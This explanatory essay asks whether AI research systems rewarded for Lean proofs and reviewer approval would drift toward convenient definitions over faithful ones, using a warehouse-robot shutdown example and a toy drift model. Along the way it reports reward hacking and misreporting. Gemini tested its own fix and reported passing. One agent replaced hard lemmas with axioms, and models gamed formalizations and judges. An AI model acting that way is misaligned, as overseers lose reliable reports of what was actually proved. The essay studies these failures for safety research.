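# Would AI systems rewarded for proofs and reviewer approval choose convenient definitions over faithful ones?

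## Definitions, proofs and what it means to be faithful to a concept

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An AI researcher, meaning an AI system that does research, can write the definitions in its theorems as well as the proofs. Developers train models for such work on verifiable rewards, which a mechanical check computes, and on reviewer approval, which comes from a human or an AI model that judges whether the research looks good.

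Suppose an AI system doing research tries to prove that some agent is "safe". It can look for a hard proof about safety as people understand the word, or it can define "safe" so that the proof is easy. A convenient definition makes the desired theorem easier to prove by departing from the intended concept. A faithful definition matches the concept in clear cases, including unusual ones. People disagree about whether training on proofs and approval would favour convenient definitions. The disagreement is partly about what proofs establish and partly about what anyone can reasonably expect of a definition.

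### What a proof assistant checks

A definition fixes what a word means. A theorem statement uses the word to make a claim, and a proof shows that the claim follows. Suppose we define an agent as "shutdown-safe" if it shuts down in every reachable state in which its off button is pressed. "This warehouse robot is shutdown-safe" is then a statement that is either true or false. A proof would go through the states the robot can reach and show that it shuts down in each one where its off button is pressed. A formalization puts the definition and the statement into exact mathematical or logical language.

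About a century ago, David Hilbert gave an equally exact definition of a proof, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Software that checks such a list line by line is called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, and its main library holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). People used to translate proofs into this form by hand, which took about 20 work-years for the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. In 2026, AI systems took over much of this work. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

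Lean checks that a formal statement is well-formed and that the proof proves it, but it can't check whether the statement matches what the author meant. Xena gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless in this case because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure of every proof would expose the mistake.

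Requiring a proof catches errors that make a statement false, but not errors that make it too easy to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is non-empty, so it is false for the empty set and can't be proved. The third reverses the order of the quantifiers, which reduces it to the claim that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as at y. That is trivially true (take x to be y), and Lean would accept a one-line proof. In the same paper's pilot study, 19% of the formalizations that a leading AI system produced from graduate-level analysis differed in some way from the original meaning.

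When a theorem depends on many definitions, a reader can no longer tell at a glance whether its formal statement is right. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The post calls the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That inference is reasonable for this theorem, because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the statement false, but it would be much weaker for a theorem that a wrong definition makes easier to prove.

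The prose around a Lean file needs its own check. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had never claimed that it did). In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a written proof that relied on a wrong factorization of x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's acceptance of that proof showed that the theorem was true, but the written argument was still wrong.

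### The two training signals

Both signals feed reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes the usual verifiable reward before adding partial credit for sound steps. The model receives a theorem statement and writes a proof, which scores 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The algorithm collects a group of attempts at the same theorem and gives each an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts in eight pass, each pass gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the model shifts towards proofs like the two that passed.

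In this arrangement, the model is given the statement to prove, so it cannot make its task easier by changing it. An AI researcher that writes its own statements can. *FormaRL* (2025) trained models to translate informal problems into Lean, with a reward that combined a syntax check and an AI model's judgment of whether the translation matched the problem. When the experimenters removed the AI model's judgment from the reward, the model quickly learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement every time, which always passed the syntax check. The corresponding fault in theorem proving is formalization gaming, in which an unfaithful formalization lets a proof succeed when it would have failed with a faithful formalization. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for this in two language models.

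Rewarding reviewer approval replaces the mechanical check with a judge. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. An AI model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten things a valid plan must contain from each of several thousand published papers. A frozen copy of the model being trained graded new plans, and the fraction of rubric items a plan satisfied was the main part of the reward. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. In early runs the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to address each item and AI judges tend to favour length, so the team imposed a length limit. *PaperGym* (2026) also uses rubrics drawn from papers as a training reward. A rubric could ask whether a definition matches its concept, but the reward would track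 faithfulness only as well as the grader could recognise it.

### Which departures are justified

"Faithful" has a fairly plain meaning when the source text is already mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests translation from textbooks into Lean, treats a formal statement as faithful when it expresses the same mathematical claim as the original. Even this can be hard to determine. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. Their result concerns the worst case, and much textbook prose is far less difficult.

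No proof can show that a formal definition of safety or knowledge matches the concept, because the concept is informal and there is no prior mathematical claim to compare the definition with. The best-known successful definition is that of "computable" in terms of Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this definition captures the informal idea of an algorithm. The thesis is philosophical, and mathematicians accept it without a proof. Nesterov knows of no seriously proposed counterexample.

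Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term, means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) quotes and discusses the four requirements he set for the new concept in 1950. The new concept must be similar to the old one, so that people can use it in most cases where they have used the old one. It must be exact, with explicit rules of use that tie it into a wider scientific system. It must be fruitful, which means it supports many general statements (empirical laws in science, theorems in logic). It must also be simple, though Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three.

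Similarity is a loose requirement. Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", and gave the example of zoologists who stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept supported more laws about animals. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats that case as largely unproblematic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, no explication is "correct" on this view, only better or worse for a purpose. An AI researcher that departs from ordinary use may therefore be doing what the zoologists did, and it would be a mistake to count every departure as a fault without asking whether it is justified.

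Carnap's list does not settle that question, and its third item, fruitfulness, makes it harder. If fruitfulness in mathematics means producing many theorems, a convenient definition will look fruitful because it does that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap never explained how to count general statements, although any of them can be multiplied endlessly through trivial variations. Dutilh Novaes and Reck set a more demanding standard, by which a concept is fruitful when it yields knowledge about the original phenomena that the old concept could not. The zoologists' concept meets this standard because it led to discoveries about actual animals, but a definition of safety does not if its theorems are only about the definition. They also find a tension between similarity and fruitfulness that remains on any reading. New knowledge comes from some mismatch between the old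 concept and the new one, so a definition cannot maximize both.

P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one is a way "to change the subject" rather than solve a philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language improves. His answer works better for some concepts than for others. Someone who asks whether a robot will stop when they press its button is already asking a clear question, and a theorem about something else doesn't answer it.

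Carnap recommended that, before proposing a definition, people clarify the old concept with examples of uses they intend and uses they do not. Alfred Tarski went further and stated conditions that any definition of truth would have to meet. The choice of examples matters because familiar ones rarely separate a good definition from a bad one. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how philosophers test an analysis, such as the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, against strange cases. Someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would deny that this person knows the time. The philosopher then revises the analysis or, sometimes, gives up the intuition, aiming for the best overall fit between the two, a "reflective equilibrium".

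Carlsmith compares the familiar cases to an AI model's training data. Two definitions can agree on all of them and still disagree on a new one. A theorem about every reachable state also covers the unusual states, and a safety theorem is most useful in those states, where nobody has observed the agent. Carlsmith adds that cases at the edge of a concept require closer agreement with the human version than everyday cases do. An AI system with a slightly odd idea of honesty, for example, might behave well enough in ordinary conversation. Some unusual cases, such as whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, may have no answer, and little may depend on them. A faithful definition has to get right the unusual cases that do have a clear answer, such as the stopped clock.

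### Four ways to make a robot "shutdown-safe"

The warehouse robot is either idle or carrying a crate, and its button is either pressed or not, which gives four states. Anyone can press the button at any time, so the robot can reach all four. If someone presses it while the robot is idle, the robot shuts down. If someone presses it while the robot is carrying a crate, the robot finishes the delivery first. Write R for the set of reachable states, P(s) for "the button is pressed in state s" and D(s) for "the robot shuts down in state s". The robot is shutdown-safe if

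for every s in R, P(s) implies D(s).

The robot is not shutdown-safe, because the state in which it carries a crate with the button pressed is a counterexample. Yet there are at least four ways to get Lean to accept a theorem that reads "this robot is shutdown-safe".

One leaves the definition alone and changes the model. If the model contains no event in which a person presses the button, R shrinks to the two unpressed states. P(s) is then never true, so the statement holds vacuously. A robot with no shutdown mechanism would pass. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* contain an arithmetical counterpart, a Lean theorem that a prime number equal to 4 is odd. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of formalized algebra problems, screens for related faults, such as a claim that some x exists without any condition on x.

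The original definition can also be satisfied vacuously. A robot that fights off anyone who reaches for its button makes the pressed states unreachable, so it meets the definition of shutdown-safe. The case is unusual, but the robot is clearly not shutdown-safe, so a faithful definition would need a further clause to exclude it.

An author can also weaken the requirement from "shuts down" to "eventually shuts down". The robot now passes, because every delivery ends. This theorem has some content, and there is a reason for the change, since a robot that stopped immediately might drop a crate on a bystander. But a robot that kept working for a year after the press would also pass. Allowing ten seconds might be enough to put the crate down, while "eventually" sets no time limit. Bastounis and colleagues found a milder weakening in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. To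 control m derivatives of a solution, a lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version uses m + 5. This weakening affects an intermediate step, and Lean still verifies the final theorem.

The third way is to assume that operators press the button only while the robot is idle. The only pressed state left in R is then the idle one, where the robot does shut down, so the proof takes two lines. Every theorem needs assumptions, and this one is stated openly. It would be true in a warehouse where a lock covers the button during deliveries. Elsewhere it removes the one hard part of the question, which is what the robot does when someone wants it to stop in the middle of a job. A cruder variant assumes that the robot obeys every press, which restates the conclusion. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026)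 lists invented helper lemmas, vacuous statements and shifts of meaning among the harder failures that remain in AI formalization.

Finally, the author can keep the name and define something else. Suppose "shutdown-safe" means that the robot never prevents anyone from pressing its button. The robot has this property, which is useful and close to the clause missing from the original definition. But it is not a weaker form of the original, because a robot can allow every press and ignore them all. The proof may be long and difficult, with no vacuous condition or suspicious assumption. Lean would accept the same proof under any other name. Someone who reads only the name, however, will believe that the robot stops when the button is pressed.

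## The case that training on proofs and approval would favour convenient definitions

An AI researcher that needs a theorem about the warehouse robot can get one quickly by changing the model, the requirement, the assumptions or the meaning of the name. It can do this without intending to mislead anyone. People who expect training to favour convenient definitions argue that the system only has to propose them occasionally. They say that convenient definitions lead to more finished theorems, reviewers miss some of the departures from the faithful definitions, and developers train the next version on the work that was approved.

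### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this argument about AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research that decides whether the next generation of agents is safe. Even assuming that no agent is "scheming" (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), they expect that the plan could produce safety assessments that are convincing and badly wrong.

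Their argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a clear test of success, and experts agree on the answer. Proving a mathematical result is one of their examples. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such test. People can still supervise some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they couldn't write down the rule they use. But human judgment is systematically flawed on other fuzzy tasks. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds.

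When developers train a system for approval on a task of this kind, they reward whatever the reviewers think is right, so training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors in AI-generated research will concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They think AI research is under more pressure to win reviewers' approval than human research, though human researchers also write for reviewers. They add that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have no practice in spotting, and that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.

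Proofs are among the crispest research tasks, but they can depend on fuzzy choices, such as what "safe" should mean in the theorem. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar choice, that of the metrics researchers use to measure progress on safety. People write most of these metrics today, and agents optimise against them. Once agents write the metrics too, a hard-to-spot flaw in a metric will pass into all the later research that relies on it. A flawed definition at the start of a series of theorems would spread its faults in the same way.

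A system trained by competent reviewers might well make fewer errors in total, but the claim is about which errors remain. Bowkis and colleagues also grant that in most fields later work exposes what reviewers missed. They worry about safety research in particular because developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Approval has a more general weakness, which *Phantom Evidence* (2026) traces to the everyday inference that work that looks convincing is probably true. The inference is reliable only as long as convincing work tends to be true, and generative AI can make work look convincing with almost no effort. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a loop in which automated reviewing rewards papers that suit the reviewer, and the systems that write papers adapt. A system may even learn to work out what its reviewer wants because, as *Measuring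 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, this is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. The argument about definitions doesn't depend on this, since a system that had never considered its reviewers could still end up with the definitions they happen to pass.

### Flawless proofs of the wrong statement

Machine-checking proofs is only a partial remedy. Lean rejects a bad proof however elegant its style, but it doesn't check whether the statement being proved expresses the intended claim, and that statement can be wrong by accident.

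In software verification, a small mistake in a definition can accidentally make a proof easy. Suppose someone translates Python programs into Lean and proves that each translation does the same as the original, but the definitions assume that every program eventually stops. The theorem is true but almost useless to someone whose program might hang. An AI model can also openly replace a problem with an easier one. Engineers once asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program that they had deliberately broken. The model fixed the program, ran the test on its own version and reported that the test passed.

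The difficulty of a proof encourages changes of this kind. A programmer who can't fix a bug can often change what the program is supposed to do, but a proof has to end at the exact statement it set out to prove. If every attempt fails, the statement may be false, and the easiest way forward is to change it or what it depends on. For example, Lean allows proofs to use the axiom of choice, which can show that a solution exists without giving a way to compute it. A model that takes the easiest path may use the axiom, and Lean will accept the proof, but a user who needed a working algorithm still won't have one. *CausalSmith* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on cause and effect in statistics, reports a cruder case in which an agent turned the hard lemmas into axioms, and the code compiled with these axioms in place of the missing proofs.

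DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make the same complaint about OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers. In 1979 the two computer scientists argued, with Alan Perlis, that a proof becomes knowledge only when mathematicians have read it, criticised it and used it. They now ask who checks the definitions. Before a system can prove an open conjecture in Lean, it has to turn the conjecture into a formal specification, which for a serious problem is itself a large and delicate piece of software. If the system gets a boundary condition wrong, it can produce a "flawless" proof of a trivial or irrelevant problem. According to DeMillo and Lipton, mathematicians auditing the OpenAI papers must first spend days on the definitions to see whether the AI system understood the question.

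Their historical example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. Euler assumed such solids were convex and had no holes. But V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to find a definition that excluded these cases. The example shows how long a definition can stay unsettled, but a convenient definition excludes awkward cases until the theorem is true, and Euler's notion had the opposite fault. It was so loose that the formula was false for some solids, and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. Mathematicians repaired the formula by excluding cases too, so a definition isn't necessarily bad because it excludes something.

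DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups are counterexamples. DeMillo and Lipton's point about specifications still holds, and it matters more now that systems find the proofs, because a failed proof is one of the few things that would make an author recheck the definition.

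### A small model of the drift

An illustrative model with hypothetical numbers shows how strong these pressures would have to be. An AI system proposes definitions, each with a theorem, and every definition is either faithful (f) or convenient (c). The system finds a proof with probability p_f for a faithful definition and p_c for a convenient one. Reviewers then accept a proved theorem with probability a_f if its definition is faithful and a_c if it is convenient, so a_c is their false acceptance rate. Developers retrain the system only on accepted work, and its next proposals contain the two kinds of definition in the same proportions as that work.

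A faithful proposal survives the round with probability p_f × a_f and a convenient one with probability p_c × a_c. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of convenient to faithful definitions by

(p_c × a_c) / (p_f × a_f).

Suppose that 80% of the first proposals are faithful and 20% are convenient. The faithful theorems are hard, so the system proves only 5% of them (p_f = 0.05), against 60% of the convenient ones (p_c = 0.6). The reviewers are fairly good, accepting 90% of the faithful definitions they see (a_f = 0.9) and 20% of the convenient ones (a_c = 0.2). Out of 1,000 proposals, the 800 faithful ones lead to 40 proofs, of which reviewers accept 36. The 200 convenient ones lead to 120 proofs, of which reviewers accept 24. Convenient definitions are now 24 of the 60 accepted results, or 40%, up from 20% of the proposals. The ratio of convenient to faithful definitions has grown by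 a factor of 0.12 / 0.045, or about 2.7, and it grows by the same factor in every later round.

| Round | Convenient share of proposals | Accepted faithful results per 1,000 proposals | Accepted convenient results per 1,000 proposals | All accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 2 | 40% | 27 | 48 | 75 |
| 3 | 64% | 16 | 77 | 93 |
| 4 | 83% | 8 | 99 | 107 |

Three rounds of retraining raise the share of convenient definitions from 20% to 83%. The number of accepted theorems rises from 60 to 107, which would look like progress to developers who counted only those, but the number of faithful results falls from 36 to 8.

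The factor of 2.7 is roughly 12 divided by 4.5. The system is 12 times as likely to prove a theorem with a convenient definition as with a faithful one, and reviewers are 4.5 times as likely to accept a faithful definition as a convenient one. One round of retraining on reviewer approval alone would reduce the convenient share from 20% to about 5%, while one round on proofs alone would raise it to 75%. So in this example, the proof requirement favours convenient definitions more strongly than reviewers favour faithful ones.

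To stop the drift, reviewers would have to bring the factor down to 1, which means

a_c = a_f × p_f / p_c.

With the numbers above, convenient definitions become rarer each round only if reviewers pass fewer than 7.5% of them. The reviewer in the example catches four out of five and so passes 20%, which makes convenient definitions more common each round.

The argument of Bowkis and colleagues suggests a worse outcome, because convenient definitions differ in how easy they are to spot. Suppose a third of them are subtle and reviewers accept those half the time, while the rest are blatant and reviewers accept only 5% of them. The average is still 20%, and the first round goes as before. But most of the convenient definitions that survive it are subtle, so the same reviewers accept 42% of the convenient definitions they see in the second round and 49% in the third. The convenient share of proposals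 now rises from 20% to 40%, then 79%, then 96%. A false acceptance rate measured before training would be out of date, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job.

### Hard theorems make the threshold stricter

The threshold depends on how often the system can prove the faithful theorem. If it succeeds 5% of the time, reviewers must pass fewer than 7.5% of convenient definitions to prevent drift. If nothing else changes, that limit falls to 1.5% when the system succeeds 1% of the time, and to 0.15% when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the limit rises to 30%.

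Review therefore has to be strictest for the problems where people most want help. A textbook exercise has a short faithful proof, so a convenient definition offers little advantage. An open problem about whether an AI system will behave safely in every reachable state may have no short proof, or no proof at all. The warehouse robot is the extreme case, because the faithful statement about it is false and p_f is therefore zero. Any accepted theorem that calls this robot "shutdown-safe" must rest on an unfaithful statement, so any false acceptance rate above zero is too high.

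### When people fix the definitions

The drift can happen only if the system can choose between definitions. If people settle on a faithful definition beforehand and hold the system to it, the share of convenient definitions stays at zero, and retraining on accepted proofs can only change how the system proves things. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends dividing the work this way, with the verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question. Miranda adds that deciding what to ask may be the part people can't outsource.

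Some projects already combine automated proof checking with human review. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports on a large Lean proof in quantum complexity theory, for which AI agents wrote all the code. The team declared the target theorem separately, and an independent program checked that the agents had proved exactly that theorem. Team members and an author of the original mathematical paper then audited the statement and every definition under it, down to Lean's most basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses.

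A formal description can easily leave out something that matters. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) proposes an AI system that invents protocols for getting several computers to agree on a shared record. The system must prove in Lean that each protocol is linearizable, which means that every operation appears to take effect at a single moment between request and response. Experts define that property in advance, but the system writes the formal description of the protocol. If the description leaves out an awkward event, the proof can succeed only because that event is missing. The warehouse robot passed in the same way when the model contained no button press.

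*GAR* (2025), a method for training theorem provers, includes a penalty for changing the formal statement a prover is given. The paper reports that provers with long chains of reasoning often learn to correct themselves, but that this useful ability can also lead them to alter the statement while writing the proof. The penalty is soft so as to preserve self-correction.

If people set a definition themselves and get it wrong, every theorem built on it will have the same fault, although training won't have caused it. They also can't set the definition in advance when finding it is the AI researcher's task, for example if the research problem is to find the correct formal meaning of "safe".

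### Credit for admitting failure

Retraining on accepted work alone throws away every honest failure. In the example, 95% of the attempts with a faithful definition end without a proof, and a system that says so gets nothing for it. Suppose that a plain report of failure instead counts in retraining as a fraction r of an accepted theorem. The average weight of a proposal is then

- faithful: p_f × a_f + (1 − p_f) × r
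- convenient: p_c × a_c + (1 − p_c) × r

Faithful proposals gain more from the change because they fail more often. With the numbers above, the two weights are equal when the credit r is about 0.14, and a larger credit reverses the drift. At r = 0.5, the factor drops from 2.7 to about 0.6, and the convenient share falls from 20% to 13%, then 9%, then under 6% over three rounds.

Developers have tried this kind of reward on a simpler task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its language model on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore scores higher on average than declining only if it is more likely right than wrong. Confident errors became rarer during training, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same. Two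 details matter for definitions. The model almost never declined at first, so the company had to teach it to decline with examples before the reward could reinforce that behaviour. An earlier version of the reward, with five levels based on how confident an answer sounded, failed because the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording.

The judge in that experiment had a reference answer to compare with, which a reviewer of a new definition doesn't have. A convenient theorem that fools the reviewer still earns full credit. Once a system has proved one, submitting it earns 0.2 on average, so admitting failure is better only if the credit for doing so, r, is above 0.2. If reviewers passed 60% of convenient definitions, r would have to exceed 0.6. But even at r = 0.5, an honest attempt at a faithful theorem earns 0.52 on average, compared with 0.50 for giving up at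 once, so training would barely encourage the system to try unless reviewers could tell a real attempt from an empty one.

### What the model assumes

In the model, retraining is copying, and some developers do train theorem provers in roughly this way. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that learns from proofs its own search finds. The developers keep only proofs that pass nontriviality tests. Where they have an informal proof for comparison, they also use a faithfulness judge to discard formal proofs that don't match it. In the model, these filters lower a_c, and whether there is any drift depends on how far they lower it.

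Convenience doesn't have to earn a reward itself in order to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that people can read off a model's outputs, the equation sets the change in its average level over one training step equal to

Cov(ω, s),

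where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. The small model is a special case. In its first round, training doubles the probability of convenient definitions and multiplies that of faithful ones by 0.75. The covariance is 0.2, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint, and the reward depended only on correctness. The language model ended up following almost every wrong hint when the hints in training were right at least half the time, but not when they were right a quarter of the time or less. With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so the habit of following hints spread along with correct answers. A convenient definition could spread with successful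 proofs for the same reason. However, the Price equation accounts for a change between two checkpoints and doesn't forecast the rest of the run. The mathematical model uses it to make a forecast by assuming that all four probabilities stay fixed.

The success rates in the example probably wouldn't stay fixed. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a similar toy model, treats the success rate of each approach as a skill that improves with practice. If the system became good enough to prove 13.3% of the faithful theorems, and nothing else changed, the drift toward convenient definitions would stop. But the post also assumes that an approach improves faster the more a system uses it, and by the second round of the example, convenient definitions already account for most of the accepted work. Whether the drift stops therefore depends on how quickly each skill improves. The post warns against taking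 the details of such models too seriously, which applies to this example too.

The speed of the drift depends on the training method as well. Reflection AI's report gives an equation for training that scores each attempt against the average of its group. If π is the share of attempts that show some behaviour, the log-odds of the behaviour change at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π),

where g measures how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. The company fitted one constant on a single run. A companion equation for the reward then predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79), and the equation for behaviours predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. In the small model the log-odds rise by the same amount every round. Under Reflection AI's equation, a behaviour that starts at 1% grows about 16 times more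 slowly at first than one that starts at 20%. Rare convenient definitions might therefore take a long time to spread, and developers would have longer to notice them.

Training can select a convenient definition only if the system proposes one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post that treats training as selection among habits of thought, suggests that many current models don't learn cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never try them during training. The 20% in the example is an assumption. The pilot study of formalizations from graduate-level analysis found departures at about that rate, but a departure doesn't necessarily make the theorem easier to prove.

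The model also assumes that a system rewarded for defining "safe" as something easy becomes more likely to do the same with "honest" or "fair". If what it learned applied only to the original concept, accepted work on old problems would have little effect on its definitions for new ones. The model also classes every definition as either convenient or faithful, although some departures from ordinary use are justified. Reviewers who accept those are not making a mistake, and a system that proposes more of them is not getting worse.

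Developers can also counter habits that the reward alone would favour. The post on behavioural selection points out that companies test models before release and change the training when they dislike the results. For definitions, this would require a test of faithfulness that is separate from the reviewers whose approval the system is training on. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that whether reviewing drifts towards appearances depends on how hard claims are to verify, and that AI could make verification easier. Lean has already made proofs easier to verify. Making definitions easier to check would lower a_c, and making faithful proofs easier to find would raise p_f. Either change could bring the factor below 1.

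## The case that proof and review would lead to good definitions

Training on proofs and reviewer approval could push AI systems towards faithful definitions. Many bad definitions make a theorem impossible to prove, and good ones may be easy to recognise once someone has proposed them. This casts doubt on the small model, in which convenient definitions spread because their theorems are easier to prove and reviewers let enough of them through.

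### A false theorem has no proof

The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Xena describes is false because it lets a, b and c be zero, so no system can earn a reward by proving it. In the small model, a definition that makes its theorem false has a success rate of zero, and a single round of retraining removes it. Retraining would probably remove many of an AI researcher's mistakes if they were all random, since a random change to a hard theorem is more likely to make it false than to make it easy to prove.

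*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three such mistakes, all false statements that survived several rounds of self-checking by the AI system. One of them used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve both rises and falls. The system neither proved the three statements nor concluded that they were false. It kept reporting a gap in the proof and proposing more drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever a gap persists.

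The same thing happens on a larger scale in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find that the formal statement was wrong, and contributors have fixed 291 such errors so far. A quick proof can reveal an error just as a disproof can, because if a prover easily settles a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, the most likely explanation is that the formal version is too weak. This check catches convenient definitions, but it depends on a history of failed attempts. A newly defined concept has no such history, so nobody knows, for example, how hard it should be to prove that a warehouse robot is shutdown-safe.

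Proofs can also show whether an assumption matters. The Lean version of one of Paul Erdős's problems in the collection included an extra hypothesis by mistake. The prover Aristotle found a proof that didn't use it, so the mistake didn't affect the result. If a proof that the robot is shutdown-safe relied on the assumption that operators press the button only while the robot is idle, a reader could see that it did.

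The classification of finite simple groups is the most impressive case. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which is called the Monster. The file that states it imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, including the 5,600 crucial ones. The proof is such good evidence for the definitions because, if the Monster had been defined incorrectly, as some other group, the real Monster would have been missing from the list and the theorem would have been false.

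A proof that every finite simple group is on the list is weaker evidence against the list being too generous. If a slip in the definition of one of the infinite families let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true. A second theorem, that everything on the list is a simple group, would catch many of these slips. Errors in a definition are harder to miss when several theorems depend on it in different ways.

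Formal proof has also improved mathematics that human reviewers had already accepted. Axiom's project had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof, along with many smaller errors such as missing hypotheses. In *Formal Conjectures*, attempts to formalize another of Erdős's problems showed that the original wording lacked several conditions, which the informal statement now includes.

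None of this determines which true statement an author should choose. There are at least two ways to repair the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Requiring a, b and c to be positive gives the real theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Requiring them to be odd also rules out zero, but it makes the proof trivial, because aⁿ + bⁿ is then even and cⁿ is odd. Lean would accept a proof of either theorem, so a system rewarded only for proofs would do better to choose the odd numbers. Readers would notice the substitution, but only because they already know the real theorem.

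Less obvious versions of this mistake have survived in practice. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a popular set of school-level problems in Lean and found some that were easier than the originals. Some left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption, and others replaced all real numbers with the non-negative ones. A model that proves the easier version gets full credit, and a successful proof gives nobody a reason to check the problem again.

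The risk also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, points out that such conjectures are relatively safe to formalize because they generally need only integers and elementary operations. A theorem about an AI system's safety needs a model of the system, its surroundings and the people who use it, which gives many more opportunities to choose a convenient definition.

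### How many good definitions are there?

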